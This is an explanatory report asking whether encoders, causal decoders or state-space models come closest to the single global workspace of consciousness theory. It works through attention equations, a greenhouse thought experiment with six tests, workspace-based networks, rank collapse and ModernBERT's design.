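# Encoders, causal decoders and state-space models: which comes closest to a single global workspace?

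## Global workspace theory and the three kinds of network

Global workspace theory tries to explain how a mind made of many specialised parts acts as a whole. It proposes that the parts work in parallel and largely independently, but share one limited store, the global workspace, whose contents are available to all of them. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed the theory to explain conscious thought in people. Engineers have built programs based on it since the 1990s, and more recently researchers have asked whether language models contain a workspace even though nobody designed them to have one.

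The answer depends a good deal on how each network moves information from one part of its input to another. In an encoder, every part of the input can draw on every other part. In a causal decoder, each part can draw only on itself and the parts before it. A state-space model compresses the earlier parts into a running summary of fixed size.

### A limited store that every specialist can read

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, the psychologist Bernard Baars (1988) described the workspace as a blackboard in a system of many information processors. These processors are specialised brain circuits that recognise faces, parse sentences or keep the body upright. They run fast, automatically and in parallel, and most of what they do never reaches the blackboard. Whether a task needs the blackboard depends little on how much computation it takes. Recognising a face takes far more computation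 than subtracting 8 from 21, yet Dehaene and Naccache (2001) point out that only the subtraction needs conscious effort. The brain has a ready-made circuit for faces, but for an unpractised sum it has to combine several circuits, which requires a common channel.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache proposed a physical form for the blackboard. Their workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest towards the front of the brain, which links systems for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. It has no fixed borders, because different circuits join and leave from moment to moment. The long-range connections make a content available where it already is, so it does not have to be copied to a separate place. On this version of the theory, a workspace in a machine need not be a separate, labelled component.

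Contents compete to enter the workspace. A word flashed on a screen sets off activity in visual circuits, which can spread to circuits for meaning and even movement without the viewer noticing anything. To enter the workspace, this activity has to set up a loop in which specialist circuits excite the workspace neurons, which send back signals that amplify the specialist circuits, which in turn keep the workspace active. Dehaene and Naccache illustrated the loop with a small simulated network. A short burst of input passed along the chain of specialist circuits and caused only brief, weak activity in the workspace, but a slightly longer burst produced lasting activity in both. In the full model, while one group of workspace neurons is active, the rest are inhibited, which keeps rival contents out.

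Neuroscientists now call this tipping *ignition*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, date it to about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. They treat it as all-or-none, so a stimulus exactly at the threshold sometimes ignites the workspace and sometimes fades, with little in between. After ignition, the workspace broadcasts the content to every connected specialist, so the viewer can say the word, remember it or act on it.

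According to Dehaene (2026) in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, one of the theory's main predictions is that there is only one workspace, with one content at a time. The evidence includes the delay in people's response to the second of two tasks that arrive in quick succession. *The Brain's Router* attributes this delay to a central decision stage that handles one task at a time, while perception and response run in parallel. People absorbed in a demanding visual task also often miss an unexpected object (inattentional blindness), in one experiment even a large black circle shown for 700 milliseconds at the centre of gaze. Words that go unseen in this way still influence later answers.

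The delay shows only that there is a queue. The theory explains the queue by a single store, but that may not be the whole explanation. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, combined overlapping tasks with uncertainty about which task was coming, and found signs of active control processes in addition to the passive bottleneck.

A content is accessible when it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, and it is part of experience when there is something it is like to have it. Whether a network has a workspace is a question about access. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that some take global workspace theory to explain only access. The theory's proponents reply that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience.

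### Four conditions for a machine

The blackboard comparison is too imprecise for checking a machine against the theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report by nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, derives four conditions from the theory, ordered from weakest to strongest.

The weakest condition requires only modules, meaning several specialised systems that can work in parallel. The modules need not be isolated from one another, and designers need not assign their roles before training.

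The workspace must also be a bottleneck, holding less than the modules can jointly supply, so some mechanism must select what goes in. Modules can share information through a small workspace with little computation, whereas schemes in which every part interacts with every other take a lot of computation as they grow. Butlin and colleagues give transformers, the networks behind most language models, as an example of such a scheme. A small workspace also forces the system to learn compact representations that different modules can use.

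Global broadcast requires the contents of the workspace to be available to all the modules, including those that process the input. Information therefore has to flow back to the input modules and change what they do. A system with modules and a bottleneck does not meet this requirement if information only flows one way, from the inputs through the store to the outputs.

The most demanding condition is state-dependent selection, which means that what enters the workspace next must depend on the system's present state as well as on outside input. Butlin and colleagues call this state-dependent "attention", but this report uses "selection" because "attention" has a different technical meaning in neural networks. They illustrate the condition with someone planning a dinner party. The goal stays in the workspace while the planner looks in the fridge, searches memory, and imagines how the food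 will taste and how the guests will get on, and each answer affects what the planner asks next.

The four conditions do not include ignition. Butlin and colleagues consider it unsettled how closely selection in a machine must resemble ignition in a brain, so a system could in principle meet all four with a much softer form of competition. Dehaene and Naccache are stricter, and in their 2026 commentary they ask for evidence of all-or-none entry before they will call the resemblance complete.

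### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A token's place in the input is called its position. Each position has its own column of vectors, with a new vector at each layer of the network.

The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, each layer has two steps. An attention step moves information between positions, and a feedforward step then processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector already there, so a vector x first becomes x + a, where a is what attention brings in from the permitted positions, and then x + a + f, where f is the feedforward step's output for x + a.

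This running total is the residual stream. What an early layer adds to it stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it out, so the residual stream looks a little like a blackboard.

The attention step works by matching. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, multiplied by the key of another, gives a score for how much the first should take from the second, and the value is the content that it takes. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

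Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The entry in row i, column j of QKᵀ is the score of position i's query against position j's key. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to one. The result at each position is therefore a weighted average of values. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

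M is the mask, which accounts for much of the difference between encoders and causal decoders. It is 0 where position i may read position j and minus infinity where it may not. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the second position's scores for them are 1, 0 and 2. With no restriction, as in an encoder, the weights are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so most of what the second position takes in comes from the token after it. In a causal decoder, the mask adds minus infinity to the third score and the weights become about 0.73, 0.27 and 0, so the later token has no influence on the second position, however relevant it is.

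Attention in this sense has little in common with the gate that global workspace theory describes. Softmax gives every permitted position some weight, however small, and Butlin and colleagues find nothing like ignition in this graded weighting. The formula also doesn't produce one winner for the whole network, since each row of the matrix gives a separate average for its own position.

### Three designs and their uses

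All three designs stack layers and keep a residual stream at every position. They differ in the step that moves information between positions.

An encoder uses full attention, so its mask is 0 everywhere and each position can read both earlier and later tokens. Google's BERT made the design popular in 2018. ModernBERT, an updated version released in December 2024 by the companies Answer.AI and LightOn with academic partners, accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. To save computation, it applies full attention only in every third layer. In the other layers, each position reads only nearby tokens on both sides. Encoders of this sort turn a finished text into vectors that other software can compare or classify, and do not write replies. They are useful for searching document collections, sorting messages and picking out names or topics.

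A causal decoder sets the mask to minus infinity for every later position. Engineers train it to predict the next token, and it generates text by making one prediction, adding the chosen token to its input and predicting again. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier positions, it stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. Most chat assistants and coding agents work this way, and *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls transformers "the current industry standard". The most relevant example for workspaces is Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic researchers reported finding a workspace-like set of representations in 2026, using a method called the Jacobian lens. Outsiders know such commercial models only in outline, so *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), which rates GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek against criteria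 drawn from global workspace theory, assumes a standard transformer where developers have not disclosed the details.

State-space models don't look up past positions. Each layer keeps a recurrent state, a fixed quantity of numbers that it updates at every token, so its memory of the past doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Mamba-3, from Lahoti and colleagues, is a recent example. At 1.5 billion parameters, its stronger version scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on language tasks. The main attraction of state-space models is that they generate text with little compute, which has become more valuable as models reason at length and work in large groups of agents. Large hybrid models from NVIDIA, Tencent and others already combine similar layers, such as those of Mamba-3's predecessor Mamba-2, with attention.

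### One workspace, many, or none?

If a transformer has a workspace, the residual stream is an obvious candidate. Butlin and colleagues found the case for it weak. They doubted that the stream forms a bottleneck, because it is as wide as the input to the network. They gave more weight to the one-way flow of information, in which each layer writes only to later layers and no module gets back what it sent to the stream. They concluded that transformers have "no one distinct workspace". *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers* considers a larger candidate, the residual streams of all positions together, and reaches a mixed conclusion. Many parts of the network write to and read from these streams, which is partial evidence of sharing, but nothing in the design limits how many items can enter.

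Dehaene and Naccache, writing after the Anthropic findings, are more favourable. They grant that a transformer lacks the brain's self-sustaining loops, but suggest that a stack of layers could stand in for a stretch of time, and that a model that reads its own output as it writes has a kind of loop. Their argument weakens the objection about direction but does less to settle how many workspaces there would be.

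According to global workspace theory, a person has one workspace, which holds one content at a time. A transformer that reads a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand residual streams, all updated in the same pass and each with its own mixture of what the others contain. One could count these streams as a single store spread over the text, as a small store at each position, or as no workspace at all, since they exchange information in pairs with no common store behind them. The theory gives little guidance here because it was developed with brains in mind. Butlin and colleagues list systems with several workspaces, perhaps serving overlapping sets of modules, among the cases they find difficult to judge.

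A network that works on many positions at once could have one workspace, many, or none. Deciding which requires tests of what makes a store of information a single store. The results may differ across the three designs, because the mask or the recurrent state determines which information can reach which position.

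## What would make a workspace one

People who agree on how a network works can still disagree about whether it has a single workspace, because "single" covers several properties that usually occur together in humans, while a machine could have only some of them. For example, a gardener who sees a wilting plant and feels the heat can think about both at once, mention both, and keep the problem in mind while fetching water.

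An imagined greenhouse helps to separate them. Five programs run it: one reads the thermometer, one watches the plants through a camera, one follows the weather forecast, one works the vents and one writes reports for the owner. They share a board with room for two short messages. The programs bid for space, and a bid counts for more if it relates to a message already on the board. A message stays up until another replaces it. Every program reads the whole board and adjusts its work. For example, the message "hot" makes the camera program check more closely for wilting leaves.

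This board passes all six tests below, but a small change to the greenhouse can make it fail any one of them.

| Test | The store passes if | A change that makes the greenhouse fail only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Joint access | the same part of the system can read two of its contents together | A shutter always covers one of the two messages, and the programs forget whatever they can no longer see. |
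| Common content | all readers receive the same content | Each program receives its own summary of the board, with the two messages in different proportions. |
| Bottleneck | it is too small for everything, so contents compete for entry | The board has room for every message. Those already up still affect which goes up next, but none has to give way. |
| Content-dependent selection | what it now holds affects what enters next | A fixed rota decides whose message goes up next. |
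| Continuity | it remains one store, updated through time | Every ten minutes a blank board replaces the old one, and the programs start afresh. |
| Re-entry | its contents return to the parts that supplied them and change their processing | The thermometer, camera and forecast programs can write on the board but cannot read it. |

Four of the tests draw on conditions Butlin and colleagues derived from the theory, with their global broadcast condition split into common content and re-entry. Their condition about modules has no test here because it concerns the parts around the store. Very simple systems can meet such requirements. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with two peripheral neurons joined to a small recurrent workspace. A system that passes all six tests may therefore have a single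 workspace but be able to do very little.

### Joint access

The first test comes from philosophy. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, call two mental states access-unified if their contents are available together for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Someone who sees a book and feels a pain can report each, and can also use both pieces of information at once by looking in the book for a remedy. The two states are access-unified even if the person never combines their contents, as long as they could.

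Bayne and Chalmers deny that everything a person can access is unified in this way. Suppose two contents can reach report and reasoning only through a narrow channel, which can carry either one but not both together. They think an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling in 1960 shows such a channel. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, then played a tone to indicate which row people should report. On average they got 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was, so about ten of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. When Sperling asked for the whole grid, they got only 4.5 right. Bayne and Chalmers grant that people might instead have all the letters at first and lose some while reporting the others.

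On either explanation, joint access conflicts with the bottleneck, because a store big enough to hold every possible pair of contents together would hardly be limited. The test therefore has to apply only to contents that are already in the store. In the greenhouse, a program must be able to read "hot" and "wilting" together while both are on the board, but the board can still pass the test if a frost warning had to wait. This also fits the theory's claim that the workspace holds one content at a time, since a single content can have parts, such as a wilting plant in a hot greenhouse.

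### Partial unity

Joint access can also fail in part, when A is accessible together with B, and B with C, but not A with C. Philosophers call this partial unity and have debated it mainly in connection with split-brain patients. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) describes a patient who looks at the word TAXABLE, placed so that TAX reaches only the right hemisphere and ABLE only the left. The patient says "able" when asked to say the word, but usually writes "tax" when asked to write it with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mostly controls. Yet in everyday life the same patients behave almost normally, and emotions in particular seem to reach both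 hemispheres.

Some researchers conclude that these patients have two streams of consciousness, and others that they have one stream that switches between the hemispheres. The philosopher Michael Lockwood suggested in 1989 that two experiences, one in each hemisphere, could each be unified with the same background emotion but not with each other. Susan Hurley also took this possibility, called partial unity, seriously. She cited three patients who, when two items appeared on opposite sides, could judge which was higher but not whether they were the same. In a reply to Hurley, the psychologist Anthony Marcel (1994) doubted that these results bear on whether consciousness is unified, and suggested that they might not concern consciousness at all.

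The main objection to partial unity is that nobody can conceive of it. No single point of view would take in all the experiences, so nothing would count as successfully imagining what it is like. *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (Schechter, 2014) replies that the same argument would rule out two separate streams, since no single point of view takes in both of those either. A single unified stream would then be the only option, whatever the evidence from patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this reply, but notes that Schechter rejects partial unity on other grounds. She thinks the evidence points to two subjects in a split-brain patient, and a shared experience would then have to belong to both of them. There may be two fears with the same content rather than one shared fear.

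The objection from conceivability has no force against partial unity of access, because one can wire a system so that one program reads A and B, another reads B and C, and none reads both A and C. Bayne and Chalmers themselves argue that a breakdown in access does not imply a breakdown in experience. Schechter's suggestion about duplicates carries over well to machines. It is hard to tell whether a brain's two hemispheres share one state or each have a copy, but in an artificial network one can check whether two parts read the same stored numbers. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache similarly wonder whether a suitably partitioned language model could host two workspaces that sometimes disagree.

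### The other five tests

A shared board differs from a good postal service in that all its readers get the same content. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) defines the workspace as a "common representational space of fixed capacity". If the vents program receives mostly "hot" and the report program mostly "wilting", both are well informed, but they are not acting on the same content. The owner may read about the leaves while the vents respond to the temperature.

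The store is a bottleneck if it is small compared with what the parts could jointly supply. The theory doesn't set a fixed maximum size. Dehaene and Naccache report that most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, but that figure need not apply to machines.

Content-dependent selection and re-entry are the hardest two to separate. Butlin and colleagues point out that once information flows from the workspace back to the modules, it is easy to make selection depend on that information. In the greenhouse with a rota, the message "hot" can still lead the camera program to discover wilting leaves, but the program has to wait its turn to post even an urgent discovery. In the greenhouse where the sensor programs cannot read the board, "hot" makes a message about wilting more likely to be posted, but it cannot prompt the camera program to look for wilting.

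Continuity concerns time, which Bayne and Chalmers set aside to concentrate on unity at a single moment. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues see working memory as the ability to keep and manipulate information in the workspace. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people and animals can unconsciously learn that a signal predicts an event if the two overlap in time. If a gap of one or two seconds separates them, learning requires conscious access, presumably because something has to hold the signal until the event arrives. If a greenhouse replaced its board every ten minutes, no single board could connect a hot morning with plants wilting that afternoon, however well each one worked.

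### A set, a stream or a workspace

A network can make contents available for many purposes without keeping them in a single store. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) made this point in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, in response to Anthropic's findings about Claude. They distinguish three increasingly strong claims. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly in reasoning, though it can't do this with most of its processing. The second is that it has a privileged stream, which is such a set unified by something, for example mechanisms that all its members share. The strongest is that it has a full workspace, which is a privileged stream that also has the structure described by global workspace theory.

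They illustrate the difference between a set and a stream with a deliberately unrealistic case. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with each group using its own mechanisms and hardly affecting the other. Together they would form a set but not a stream. In the greenhouse, this would be like having private wires that carry useful information between programs, but no board.

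A privileged set can fail all six tests, since its members only have to be accessible one by one. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues list four signs of a stream: limited capacity, competition for entry, an influence of present contents on later ones, and a coherent picture that develops over time. These correspond to the tests for a bottleneck, content-dependent selection and continuity. Their account also requires joint access, because they expect all current contents to influence what enters next, so some mechanism has to receive those contents together.

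According to Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, a stream becomes a workspace when it connects specialised modules and sends the same information to each, which is the test of common content. Re-entry follows if the modules that receive the information include those that supplied it. In Anthropic's results, they found strong evidence of a privileged set and signs of a stream, but were not convinced that a stream exists.

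### Networks with a built-in shared store

Engineers have built networks with an explicit workspace, so the tests can be tried on networks where the store's location is known. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced the direct exchanges between parts of a network with a store made of a few slots, each a vector. In their transformer version, every position counts as a specialist.

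At each stage the specialists first write to the slots and then read from them, and both steps use attention. For writing, the queries come from the slots and the keys and values from the specialists, so what a slot already holds affects what it takes in. In a stricter version only the specialists with the highest scores may write, five of them in one experiment. For reading, the roles are reversed. A specialist with vector h sends a query to the slots and updates itself to

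h + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the values of the slots, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one.

This design passes most of the tests. It has few slots, their present contents affect what enters, the specialists that write also read, and each specialist can draw on several slots at once. It may fail the test of common content, because every specialist computes its own weights for reading the slots. With two slots, one specialist might take 90 per cent from the first and another 80 per cent from the second. Goyal and colleagues describe this as broadcasting the contents to all specialists, and the design would pass a lenient version of the test, since every specialist can read the same slots. It fails the strict version because the specialists receive different mixtures.

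Continuity depends on the task. The slots persist from layer to layer in a transformer and from moment to moment in a recurrent network. But for tasks in which the network generates a sequence step by step, Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate version of the workspace for each position, even though the diagram of the network shows only one.

The experiments suggest that a small store can be useful, though not equally on every task. In one, Goyal and colleagues had a network predict the paths of bouncing balls and scored how cleanly it kept the balls apart, with 1 as a perfect score. The network scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten, so the bottleneck helped only within a certain range of sizes. On a task that required tracking a hidden object in videos, the workspace raised accuracy only from 70.8 to 71.3 per cent. Butlin and colleagues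 also question whether these specialists are really specialised, since they process different tokens or image patches but contribute to a single task in much the same way.

In *Perceiver*, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) designed a network to handle very large inputs of any kind, without global workspace theory in mind. To do this, the network uses attention to repeatedly bring information from the input into a small set of internal vectors. In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) argued that these vectors function as a workspace. Their criteria were that a workspace can deal with a changing set of modules, attend to them selectively, and both maintain and manipulate information over time.

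To test this, Juliani and colleagues trained a small Perceiver on memory tasks and compared it with three versions that lacked one or both of its attention mechanisms. One mechanism reads from and writes to the modules, and the other lets the parts of the workspace read each other. In one task, the network had to name the digit it had seen two steps earlier while a distracting digit appeared elsewhere. The full Perceiver scored 0.72 and the reduced versions between 0.32 and 0.51. The hardest task, meant to require all four abilities, asked for the sum, minimum or maximum of digits at certain locations. In the results table, the full Perceiver and the version whose workspace parts cannot read each other both scored 0.56, although Juliani and colleagues write that only the full network beat chance. This task therefore gives weaker support than they suggest for their claim that a workspace needs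 both mechanisms.

None of these tasks measures re-entry, the Perceiver's weakest point. In the experiments, an image network processes each new picture before the workspace reads it, and the workspace's output is used to give an answer and reconstruct the picture. Butlin and colleagues concluded that the Perceiver lacks global broadcast because its input modules do not generally receive anything back from the workspace. It resembles the greenhouse whose sensor programs can write on the board but not read it. This version of the Perceiver passes the tests of joint access, bottleneck, content-dependent selection and continuity. On common content, it has the same difficulty as the network of Goyal and colleagues, since its readers also use attention to select what they take.

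A later network does better on re-entry. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) trained a controller to pass information between modules through a workspace. The network had to add two numbers by sending one of them from an input module to a module that adds 1, repeating that step as many times as necessary, and then sending the result to an output module. The adding module gets its own result back through the workspace each time and adds 1 again. The network did better than ordinary transformers and an older type of recurrent network on sums that had not appeared in training.

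But this network has so few modules that it provides little evidence about broadcast to many specialists. VanRullen and Kanai (2020) had already asked in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* how many modules a store must connect to count as a global workspace, and left the question open.

### Whether all six are needed

Some researchers would not require a network to pass every test. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suspect that many of the theory's architectural requirements are peculiar to humans, and they are not particularly concerned about whether language models meet them all. They add that sending the same information to every module may be an idealisation even for the brain. Anthropic instead looked for five functional properties: whether Claude can report certain contents, bring them to mind on request, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and whether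 routine processing can proceed without them. A network could have all five properties without having a single store.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* takes the opposite view. It argues that Anthropic found a workspace only in a different sense, because traditional workspaces involve modules and re-entrant dynamics, which language models "just flatly lack". Dehaene and Naccache take a middle position. They consider the lack of self-sustaining loops a key difference from the brain, but treat the brain's dedicated workspace cells as a detail that machines could do without.

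This disagreement is partly about what the question is. Joint access, common content and continuity help establish how many stores there are, while the bottleneck, content-dependent selection and re-entry bear more on whether a store works as the theory describes. The greenhouse whose board has room for every message has one store, but that store is not a workspace because it has no bottleneck. The greenhouse with a new board every ten minutes has a workspace at any given moment, but 144 different ones over a day.

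## Encoders: every position reads every other

In an encoder, every part of the input can read every other part, so it is an obvious place to look for a shared store. This helps with a sentence such as "The bank by the river flooded", where "bank" might mean the river's edge or a financial company's branch, and the most helpful clue, "river", comes three words later. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same word to explain why a network needs context, since it should not represent "bank" identically in "river bank" and "bank account".

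### One layer, step by step

Suppose each word is one token, so the network starts with six vectors. Before the first layer, the vector for "bank" is the same as it would be in a sentence about loans, except for any information about its position in the sentence.

If the query of "bank" scores 2 against the keys of "bank" and "river", 1 against that of "flooded" and 0 against those of the other three words, softmax gives "bank" and "river" weights of 0.36 each, "flooded" 0.13 and the other three 0.05 each. After the weighted sum is added to the residual stream at "bank", the feedforward step can strengthen the riverside meaning and weaken the financial one.

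The other five positions do the same at the same time, each with its own query. All of them read the vectors from before the layer began. In the first layer, "flooded" reads a vector for "bank" that is still ambiguous. In the second, it reads one that already includes information from "river". Over several layers, the vectors can come to represent one consistent interpretation, though the sentence could still refer to a flooded bank branch.

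Every position in an encoder can read every token in a single layer. No design could give better joint access, because every position can read any two contents in the same step. But a position may not use both. An attention weight can be close to zero, and each head outputs a single weighted sum, from which later steps may be unable to recover the separate parts.

### The same inputs in different mixtures

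Positions that can all read the same contents do not necessarily receive the same content. Take just three of the words, with these attention weights:

| Reader | Weight on "bank" | Weight on "river" | Weight on "flooded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "river" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "flooded" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Now give each value two entries, the first for water and the second for money. (The entries in real networks rarely have such neat meanings.) Let the values be (1, 1) for "bank", (2, 0) for "river" and (1, 0) for "flooded". The position of "bank" then receives

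0.4 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0.4)

while "river" receives (1.7, 0.2) and "flooded" receives (1.2, 0.5). Three readers have drawn on the same three values and come away with three different vectors. A text of n tokens produces n mixtures in every attention head of every layer. This is the greenhouse in which each program gets its own summary of the board, and it fails the strict test of common content.

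The exception is when the scores do not depend on which position is reading. If all three rows were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, every position would receive (1.4, 0.4). Attention would then work as a true broadcast, and the positions would still differ, because each adds the common vector to its own residual stream. This is fairly close to global workspace theory, in which specialists keep their own material and share one message. But "bank" could no longer take more from "river" than its neighbours do. Full attention is useful largely because each position can draw on the content relevant to it, and the more it does so, the less content the positions have in common.

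### Rank collapse

Repeated attention can push all positions towards the same vector. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved this in *Attention is not all you need* for networks made only of attention layers. These networks have no feedforward steps or residual connections, so each layer replaces the old vectors, whereas a layer in a normal transformer adds to them.

To follow the result, stack the vectors of all positions as the rows of a matrix. If the rows are identical, the matrix has rank one, hence the name "rank collapse". Find the single vector closest to all the rows, subtract it from each, and let r be the size of what remains. The larger r is, the more the positions differ. For a network with L layers and H attention heads per layer, Dong and colleagues showed that

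r after L layers ≤ (4βH / √d)^((3^L − 1)/2) × (r at the start)^(3^L)

Here β is a limit on the size of the learned weights and d is the number of entries in each key. The 3^L means each layer can cube the difference between positions. If the factor in the first bracket is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the limit on r falls to 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The formula guarantees collapse only when the weights are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse far more widely in experiments.

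Ordinary repeated averaging would shrink the differences much more slowly. With attention, the shrinking speeds up because the weights depend on the vectors being averaged. As the vectors become more alike, so do the rows of the attention matrix, and the next round of averaging comes closer to giving every position the same result. Pure attention therefore ends in the case with equal rows, but without the residual streams that kept the positions distinct there.

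A network in this state would pass the test of common content, but the shared content would be useless. Every position would hold the same vector, so none would carry distinct information, and the network could not distinguish "bank" from "river".

Residual connections prevent this. Because each layer adds to the old vector, a position's original content can always pass through the whole network unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that with residual connections, there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which r never shrinks at any depth. Feedforward steps help less. They multiply the factor in the first bracket by the most a step can stretch a difference, which slows the collapse but may not stop it.

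Dong and colleagues also ran three language transformers, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 passages from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly without their residual connections. The feedforward steps made no visible difference, but this was hardly a fair test because the networks had learned to use them with the residual connections in place.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position, can keep the vectors distinct indefinitely if the weights are suitable. This corrected Dong and colleagues, who had concluded that layer normalisation does nothing to prevent collapse. The 2024 paper also showed that pure attention collapses whenever there is one token that all the others can read, directly or through intermediaries, so collapse happens with a causal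 mask as well as in encoders. It is slower when positions read only their neighbours, because information then needs more layers to spread.

### How alike positions become in trained networks

Complete networks stop well short of collapse. Wu and colleagues passed 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, ALBERT, GPT-2 and T5 and found that the token vectors kept full rank at every layer, although the angles between them narrowed with depth. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a partial collapse in GPT-2 and in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Groups of token vectors came to point in exactly the same direction, but the whole set never did.

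Tokens grow more alike with depth in some encoders but not others. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, found that they did so in four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Tokens grew less alike in a small vision transformer trained on another collection, and their similarity went up and down in a BERT-type language encoder. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, found that in three sizes of vision transformer, similarity dropped sharply at the start, stayed low through the middle layers and rose in the last three or four.

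Similar vectors are also weak evidence of shared content. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that tokens within the same sentence are closer together in the newer encoders RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra than in BERT, and interprets this as a sign that the words share more context. But vectors can also point the same way because they share a component that is present whatever the text, and such a component would give the readers no information about this sentence.

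Most researchers treat growing similarity as a fault to correct, though *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues that some of it helps. Either way, an encoder needs its positions to stay different in order to work, and these measurements give no evidence that one message reaches them all.

### Global attention in every third layer

ModernBERT has 22 layers in its base version and 28 in its large one (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*). Only every third layer uses full attention, so every position reads every other in just seven or eight layers of the base version and nine or ten of the large one. In the other layers, each position reads only a 128-token window, roughly 64 tokens on either side.

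The sentence about the bank fits inside the window, so each of its six words can attend to all the others in every layer. In a document of the maximum 8,192 tokens, each position in a local layer can attend to only about one sixty-fourth of the text. If a report mentions heavy rain on its first page and a flooded bank on its last, a layer can combine the two only if it has full attention, or if an earlier full-attention layer has already carried information about one to a position near the other.

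Warner and colleagues credit local attention for ModernBERT's speed on long inputs of varying length, where it processed about twice as many tokens per second as its closest rival. Every position can still read every other, since one layer of full attention is enough for that. But far fewer layers allow this for a long text than for a short one, and the local layers in between work on many overlapping neighbourhoods, which is even less like a single global workspace.

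### No bottleneck until the output

An encoder's store grows with its input, so nothing has to be removed to make room for something else. ModernBERT-base keeps 768 numbers at each position, or 4,608 for the six words about the bank and about 6.3 million for a document of maximum length.

Softmax creates a kind of competition, because the weights in each row must add up to one. When "bank" gives more attention to "river", it gives less to the other words. But a low weight does not remove a word from the store. In the example, "by" has a weight of only 0.05 for "bank", yet it keeps its whole vector, and any other position can still give it a large weight. An encoder therefore resembles the greenhouse whose board has room for every message.

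Many encoders do squeeze the text into a small space at the end. They put an extra token, usually known as CLS (for "classification"), in front of the text, and it takes part in attention like any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how a classifier uses it. After the last layer, the vector h at this position serves as a summary of the whole input, and the classifier computes

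softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned weights. The result is a probability for each category, such as "about rivers" or "about finance". The summary has the same length whether the text is a sentence or a long report, so this is a real bottleneck.

Document search shows how much such a summary loses. Warner and colleagues compared storing a single vector for each document with storing one for every token. After training for the task on short texts only, ModernBERT-base scored 27.4 out of 100 on long documents with single vectors and 80.2 with one per token. Further training on long documents raised the single-vector score to 44.0. The researchers also trained the two methods differently, so compression may not explain the whole gap. On a standard set of search tasks with mostly shorter texts, the scores were closer, at 41.6 and 51.3.

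In a classifier, the summary is used only after the layers that produced it have finished, so it comes too late to act as a workspace for them. Inside the network, however, every other position can also read the summary token, so it might act as a workspace there.

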